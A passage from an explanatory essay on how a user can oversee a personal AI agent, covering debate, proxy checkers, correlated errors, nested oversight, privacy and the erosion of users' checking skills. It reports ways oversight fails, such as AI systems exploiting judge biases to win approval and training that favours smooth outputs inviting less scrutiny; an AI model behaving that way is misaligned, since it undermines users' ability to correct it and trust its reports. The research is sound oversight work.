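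The AI judges' scores in the 2026 trial suggest that open consultancy would have been hard to beat there. Before seeing any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the same questions correctly. A participant who accepted one of these models' answers would have done far better than the people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model and decided for themselves.

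Recchia and colleagues came closer to a direct test. In the first of their two studies with GPT-4, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Showing both sides seems to have made people less willing to follow the model, which helps when it is wrong and tends to hurt when it is right.

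Debate could still be worth using where the agent is unreliable. People who are right 58% of the time after a debate would do better deferring to an agent that is right 90% of the time, but not to one that is right half the time. The trial questions were about facts that current models mostly know. Nobody has measured how often personal agents are right about their users' reasoning, so Ruth cannot tell whether she would do better using debate or deferring to her agent.

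### Help that depends on being right

*Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, describes an AI assistant that searches the web and writes a report to help people rate the factual accuracy of AI answers. The assistant was better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than human experts, which makes the setup a form of sandwiching.

Bridgers warned in that talk that an average can hide harm. Suppose a rater working alone judges 70 of 100 answers correctly, and is equally accurate on the 80 that the assistant gets right and the 20 that it gets wrong. With the assistant's help, she judges 76 of the 80 correctly but only 6 of the 20, down from 14. Her total still rises from 70 to 82. The four she gets wrong among the 80 are a sign that she sometimes trusts the assistant too little. Bridgers presented this pattern as something an experiment might find and had no results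 to report at the time.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the assistant did improve raters' accuracy. Raters relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and own label for the answer, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence was also more accurate than using either alone.

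Confidence-based sharing requires an AI whose stated confidence tracks its accuracy. A developer can test this on questions with known answers, but Ruth can't test it on verdicts about her. She can more easily apply the other finding, by asking a second agent for the records relevant to the warning and telling it not to give its opinion.

### A figure that Ruth can check

A second agent with the same records could supply the comparison that Ruth's agent left out by reporting that 35% of her other plans (56 of 160) also ran over cost. She doesn't need to know how either agent thinks or trust the second one, because she can check the figure herself.

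She could use the random sample of 30 described earlier and accept the figure if she finds at least seven overruns. Suppose the second agent has made a mistake and only 16 of the 160, or 10%, ran over. Her sample then has about a 1 in 70 chance of containing seven or more. If the true figure is 35%, the sample will contain at least seven about 19 times in 20.

Zhang and colleagues explain in general terms when such checks justify accepting a claim the user could not have produced. The user sets one limit on the chance of accepting a false claim and another on the chance of rejecting a true one. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI answers. Ruth can calculate that chance only because she draws the 30 records herself instead of letting the second agent choose them.

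Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time. It then passes five checks at most about 3% of the time. But a true claim might pass each check only 98% of the time, because the AI may answer a fair question badly or the user may misread a record. It would then pass five checks about 90% of the time, and twenty only about 67% of the time. A tired user who makes more mistakes on each check will reject true claims even more often.

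Their account covers only claims that are definitely true or false. The claim that a plan ran over can qualify once Ruth has said which notes were forecasts and which payments count, but she and the agent would need to agree on a definition of poor judgement before the claim that hers is poor could qualify. If the second agent says only that it has reviewed everything and also thinks she underestimates, she has a second opinion but still can't check the first agent's conclusion.

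A proxy makes part of a claim checkable when it finds something Ruth can test without trusting the proxy. Searching 200 records for a missing comparison is slow, but confirming the comparison takes much less work once another agent has found it. The same is true when a proxy finds one clause in a lease, or a reply that shows the user misread an old email. A proxy may not be able to make the whole warning checkable. The 35% figure removes the support for the idea that friends are the problem, but it doesn't show how much the overruns cost or how the first agent weighed them. It also means that 70 of Ruth's 200 plans ran over, so she might reasonably add a margin to her estimate no matter who is selling.

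### Errors that the agent and its proxy share

When a proxy gives only a verdict, its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers tend to make together because of a shared cause.

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a proxy misses one error in five, whatever its cause. The proxy catches eight errors and misses two. Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from a mistake the proxy also makes, such as reading a spending ceiling as a forecast. The proxy misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six errors remain.

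If the agent makes *E* errors, and the proxy misses the fraction *s* whose cause it shares and a fraction *m* of the rest, then *E*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*) errors remain. A second proxy that shares the same causes helps only with errors that have other causes.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Errors left after one proxy | Errors left after two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.4 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2.8 |
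| Half | 6 | 5.2 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 7.6 |

If the agent makes ten errors and half of them have causes that the proxy shares, the proxy will miss those five even if it catches all the others. A much weaker proxy that shares none of these causes but misses two errors in five would miss only four. Ruth may therefore do better with a proxy that differs from her agent than with a more capable one that resembles it.

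The proxy will also object to some correct conclusions. If it objects to 10% of the agent's 90 correct conclusions, it raises nine false objections. If the errors are independent, it also raises eight true ones, so about half of its objections are right. If half the errors have a shared cause, it raises only four true ones, so fewer than a third of its objections are right. Ruth would have to settle each disagreement, which is another reason to prefer objections that point to a record.

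Evidence from AI judges suggests that mixing models can help. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, AI judges received either a true or a false background belief, saw a debate and discussed it in panels of seven. When panels mixed models from several companies, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

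In the single-model panels, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The single-model result is some evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least among copies of one model. However, the mixed panels had varied personas as well as different models. The researchers also planted the false beliefs, so the results don't measure how often two models make the same mistake on their own.

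Ruth could roughly estimate how much the two agents' errors overlap by giving both 100 questions whose answers she can look up. If each gets ten wrong and their errors are independent, they should share only about one. If they share five or six, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. But as with the 300 errands, a low overlap on receipts and opening times would be little evidence of a low overlap when they judge her reasoning.

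A proxy that uses another company's model could still make the same errors as the first agent if those errors come from the records. Both agents would see the same ambiguous note about the kitchen, and both could adopt the opinion of Ruth's sister from the same email. To keep the proxy from repeating these errors, Ruth would have to tell it what her notes meant and withhold her sister's email. She should also withhold the first agent's conclusion, since a checker that has read it may look for evidence that supports it.

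### Who checks the proxy

Ruth needs a proxy because she cannot fully evaluate her agent. If she can't evaluate the proxy either, she seems to need another one to check it, and then another. Each proxy may catch some mistakes, but she never knows whether the last one is sound.

The regress stops early when the proxy gives her something she can test. Her sample of 30 decisions is equally good evidence whether the 35% figure came from a careful accountant or an unreliable chatbot. Debate is meant to stop the regress similarly, by having two proxies check each other until the judge has only a small question to decide. This fails if both debaters share a blind spot, because neither will raise what both have missed, and in the 2026 trial both were copies of the same model.

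If the proxy can give only a verdict, Ruth has to stop at a source she has independent grounds to trust. An accountant's professional record and liability could give her grounds to trust his figures. For an AI checker, Zhang and colleagues require a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the other AI says. Good average performance is not enough, because AI judges tend to favour answers for their position or length, or because the judges wrote them, and a system trying to win approval could exploit any of these biases.

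Some researchers build chains of checkers. In nested oversight, a trusted but weaker system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps oversee one that is stronger still. Each checker faces a smaller gap in ability, but every link can fail. If each of five links works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 59% of the time.

Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 using four games that stand in for oversight: the party game Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises their result: at a fixed gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but all four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

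Engels and colleagues expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. In an even contest, a player rated 200 points below her opponent can expect about 24% of the total score, and a player rated 400 below can expect about 9%. An oversight game can favour the overseer, for example if its rules make lying difficult, and debate may do better for that reason. But a fixed advantage will not keep up with an opponent that keeps improving.

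Ruth has no Elo rating as a judge of her own cost estimates, and her dispute with the agent, unlike the games, has no clear winner. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a checking arrangement that works with this year's agent will work as well with its successor. She can upgrade the proxy along with the agent, but she will still have to decide between them.

### What the proxy gets to see

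Independent checking reduces privacy. A second agent needs the records that the first one left out to find the missing comparison, so another company may end up holding Ruth's mail, notes and bank statements, along with messages from friends who have not agreed to this. The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* warns that technology companies may review personal information that users give to agents and use it to improve their products. Its writer connected a Gmail account that he uses only for shopping.

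Nguyen advises in Hindustan Times that a user who stops using an agent should wipe its memory as well as disconnect the accounts. If Ruth hires a proxy for one purchase, she should do this as soon as it has finished.

Ruth could share less by giving the proxy a table with her estimates, the final costs and a column marking each plan "friend" or "other". The proxy could then compare the two groups without reading anybody's mail. But if her first agent prepared the table, the proxy would be relying on that agent's choices about who counts as a friend and which notes were forecasts. Showing the proxy only the 14 cited records would protect her privacy even better, but would prevent it from finding what the agent had left out. Ruth could instead prepare the table herself, using the 40 friends' plans and a random sample of the others. This would take several hours, but it would protect her privacy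 and keep the check independent.

Some companies already use people to check an AI agent's work or do part of it. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report, describes three. Dazzle, led by former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, pays people to check its software's recommendations and take over tasks the software cannot handle with confidence. Duckbill lets other developers connect their software to its network of workers and splits tasks into smaller ones that people can do reliably. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep automated systems out.

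Mayer described a customer who wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass tabletop. The AI mixed up the types of glass and began to consider whether the tabletop would fit the window. A human worker quickly noticed and took over. The worker was a good proxy because catching the mistake required knowing something about windows and tables, but almost nothing about the customer.

That kind of checker would be less useful for a claim about a person. Dazzle also draws conclusions from photos on a user's phone. When a teacher asked Mayer for three qualities that made her daughter special, the software described the girl as empathetic, creative and an animal lover, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Used AI to Describe Her Daughter*. Mayer thought the answer was perfect, but some commenters objected that it would fit many children. A stranger paid to review it could confirm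 that the photos show animals, but would have no good way to tell whether the child is unusually empathetic.

A worker checking the warning about Ruth would have to read her mail and would still face the same limit. Vesti.bg notes that users may believe they are dealing only with an AI and may share things they would not tell another person. Before she connects her accounts, Ruth should therefore find out whether her agent's developer uses human checkers.

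## How reliance changes the user's ability to oversee

Every check Ruth can make depends at some point on her own abilities. She has to notice that the agent never compared her friends' plans with her other plans, and remember what a note like "kitchen, £4,000" meant. She may find both harder after five years with the agent, because it will have done much of the work that now keeps her in practice.

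### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and know about what the system is doing, yet they still have to take over when it fails. These failures tend to be rare and difficult, so they demand more skill than the routine work the operators have stopped doing.

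Suppose Ruth's agent gives her 300 conclusions a year. If 10% are wrong, she has 30 chances to practise catching an error, compared with three if a better agent gets 1% wrong.

Ruth is probably still better off with the better agent. If she caught half of the first agent's errors, 15 would get past her, while the second agent makes only three. Even if she caught none of those three, they would have to be more than five times as harmful on average as the 15 to leave her worse off. The irony therefore doesn't justify choosing a worse agent, but it is a reason not to count on Ruth's vigilance to catch a good agent's rare mistakes.

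### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents, arguing that people who oversee them gradually lose the abilities that oversight requires, and that current products make this worse. They cite evidence from different sources for each of their four main premises.

| Premise | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
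|---|---|---|
| Oversight takes sustained attention, knowledge of the task and a readiness to doubt | Interviews with software developers | Decades of research on automation |
| Agents give users fewer occasions to exercise these abilities | Developers who feel distant from the code they review | Studies of chatbot users |
| The abilities weaken without exercise | Users' own reports | Experiments with chatbots, and research on older automation |
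| Approvals from weakened overseers train agents to invite less scrutiny | None | Research on flattery and on training with human ratings |

The direct evidence is strongest for the first two premises. The developers Dhanorkar's team interviewed often skimmed their agents' reasoning, and approval records in Claude Code suggest that many users stop reading requests closely. But inattention doesn't imply lost ability, since a developer who approves a command without reading it may still be able to judge it.

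The third premise therefore matters most, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that measured agent users' abilities over time. Much of their evidence is also about people who let an AI do a task for them, which differs from overseeing the AI. Someone who carefully reads everything her agent writes may be getting useful practice at reading. The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" is better supported for people who have mostly stopped checking their agent's work than for people who still check it.

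### What people can do after the AI is gone

The best experiments on the third premise use chatbots. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials in which some participants had access to GPT-5 while they solved problems, then lost it without warning. The other participants never had access. Everyone then answered the same three final problems unaided.

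| Task | People analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever using it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second trial instead screened people with an initial test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

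Participants who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although this difference was not significant in the second trial. In that trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference, but the groups had scored about the same at the start.

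The gap more likely reflects missed practice and reduced effort than forgetting, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the gap would last until the next day. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill closer to oversight. They asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks using a programming library they had never used, and randomly gave half of them a chatbot that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

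The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they suggest, plausibly, that the programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Four people who left all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to reduce learning further, because its user doesn't have to work out what to ask, but they did not test one.

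These trials mainly show that people learn less while an AI does the work. Ruth has estimated costs for years, so her risk is losing a skill she already has. The best-known evidence of this kind of loss comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2025 study found that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study was observational and covered only 19 doctors. The patients before and after also differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

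*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice style suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite competition teams. The data cannot show whether AI slowed anyone down. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since the datasets with millions of observations rarely record what people learned, and the experiments that do record it have at most about a thousand participants.

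### Disempowerment in real conversations

A user can also keep her skills but stop using them on her own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information.

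One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. With only four levels, many "mild" conversations could still have been rated "moderate", so the severe figures are probably more reliable.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in software development. Ruth's question about a friend's business is partly about a relationship, so the overall average may understate her risk.

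The researchers also found conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets something a month later may never tell Claude.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was lower for conversations in which users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified these partly by users' expressions of regret.

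Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, people were confiding in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

None of this shows that users became less capable. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI need not be disempowering, and Ruth might be glad she deferred to a correct warning. Their results are more troubling as evidence about ratings, because users who had apparently come to believe something false were often pleased with the conversation.

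### How approval can reward the wrong agent

Mitchell and colleagues' fourth premise describes a feedback loop. If users approve work they haven't judged properly, and a developer treats their approval as a sign of success, training will favour whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make users less likely to look closely, so their next approvals are even weaker evidence that the work is good.

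Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of an agent. The careful version is right 80% of the time, but it lists so many doubts that users approve only 95% of its correct answers. The smooth version is right 70% of the time, and users approve all of its correct answers. Which version gets more approvals depends on how many wrong answers users reject.

| Wrong answers that users reject | Approval of the careful version | Approval of the smooth version |
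|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 79% |
| 40% | 88% | 88% |
| 10% | 94% | 97% |

Users' approval favours the more accurate agent if they reject more than 40% of wrong answers, and the less accurate agent if they reject fewer. A fairly small loss of skill could therefore change which agent the developer releases.

Developers do not have to use raw approval in this way. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the reward models that Anthropic uses, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering, so the model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but did little to correct it.

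The loop is therefore plausible, and there is evidence for some of its parts. Users sometimes give high ratings to conversations that may harm them, but nobody has shown that training an agent on those ratings makes users' later judgments worse.

### Knowing when to doubt

People have always handed skills over to tools, often with little harm. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did no lasting harm to people's abilities. By this reasoning, if Ruth's agent can find invoices in seconds, she loses nothing important by forgetting how she used to file them.

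Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise. A GPS's errors are also easier to notice. A driver usually finds out that her GPS is wrong when she doesn't arrive, so she can tell when to doubt it even if she can't navigate. Ruth's agent could be wrong about her for years without any such obvious sign.

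The skill Ruth most needs to keep is therefore knowing when to doubt the agent, which is different from being suspicious of it in general. Her doubts, like her rechecks, are useful only if they are about wrong conclusions more often than right ones.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested how people perform when an AI gives them misleading advice. On five questions about art, such advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. Among dermatology professionals answering questions in their own field, it lowered accuracy from 51% to 44%. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, which suggests that many of them were simply less willing to take its advice. When the AI's quality dropped partway through another experiment, participants' performance fell sharply and only partly recovered. This is a bad sign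 for users of personal agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model at any time.

People respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who had seen an AI tool make one error offered an average of $0.27 to use it, while those who had seen five offered $0.21. But errors on easy tasks did not discourage them more than errors on hard ones, although failing at an easy task might seem a stronger warning. Ruth will see few errors if her agent is good, or if its errors are hard to notice.

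*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this skill over time. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they had it, but their unaided accuracy after the conversations was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0. However, their unaided accuracy before each session's conversations did not change significantly, and everyone used the AI, so the decline may have had another cause. Participants were also learning to doubt the news rather than the AI, which they had little reason to doubt because the researchers had removed the items it misjudged in testing.

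Ruth could lose the specific knowledge and evidence she needs to correct the agent. She can now tell it that £4,000 was a ceiling, because she chose the figure. If the agent drafts her estimates for the next two years and she only approves them, she may not know what the figures were for. She will also have no recent estimates of her own to compare with the bills, so nobody will be able to tell whether she still underestimates. The agent could keep assuming that she does only because she has stopped producing evidence against it.

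### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is for Ruth to write down her own answer before she sees the agent's, though this does not seem to be enough by itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. It would also give Ruth a record of her unaided estimates. However, participants in the study by Rani's team rated each item before talking to the AI and showed no lasting improvement. Recchia's freelancers gave an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may still have helped a little.

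Another approach is deliberate friction, which makes the user stop and think before she accepts something. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several kinds of friction for people using AI to write. Participants were generally less accurate on the three of five tasks that contained planted errors. Few of the differences in over-reliance between the kinds of friction were statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which gives a company selling a personal agent little reason to build one.

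*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with logic puzzles in which participants used AI more when there was less friction in asking for help. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone. Skill was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked. This suggests that Ruth doesn't need to ration her questions if she makes a serious attempt first.

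The evidence for hints is better. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them partly prevented this. Ruth could get similar practice from the rule that lets her agent volunteer facts but not diagnoses.

Regular unaided practice is the most direct remedy for a skill that fades without use. *AI as Teammate* (2026) recommends it for doctors in training and notes that their assessments should reveal any decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee agents, but neither paper tested it. Many of Mitchell and colleagues' other measures, such as rotating staff and enforcing breaks, assume an employer, so Ruth would have to impose them on herself. Once a month, she could estimate the cost of one plan without the agent and compare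 her figure with the bill, which would take perhaps twenty minutes. That would keep her in practice at estimating, though not necessarily at doubting the agent.

To practise doubt, Ruth would need wrong conclusions to catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices, as Anthropic did with its testers. A second agent could give Ruth 20 claims about her spending. All would cite real records, but ten would describe patterns that don't exist. If she questioned seven of the false claims and two of the true ones, she would have a rough measure of how well her rechecks work, which she has lacked since the agent first criticised her. With only 20 claims, the measure would have a wide margin of error, and the second agent could plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody already knows how to recognise.
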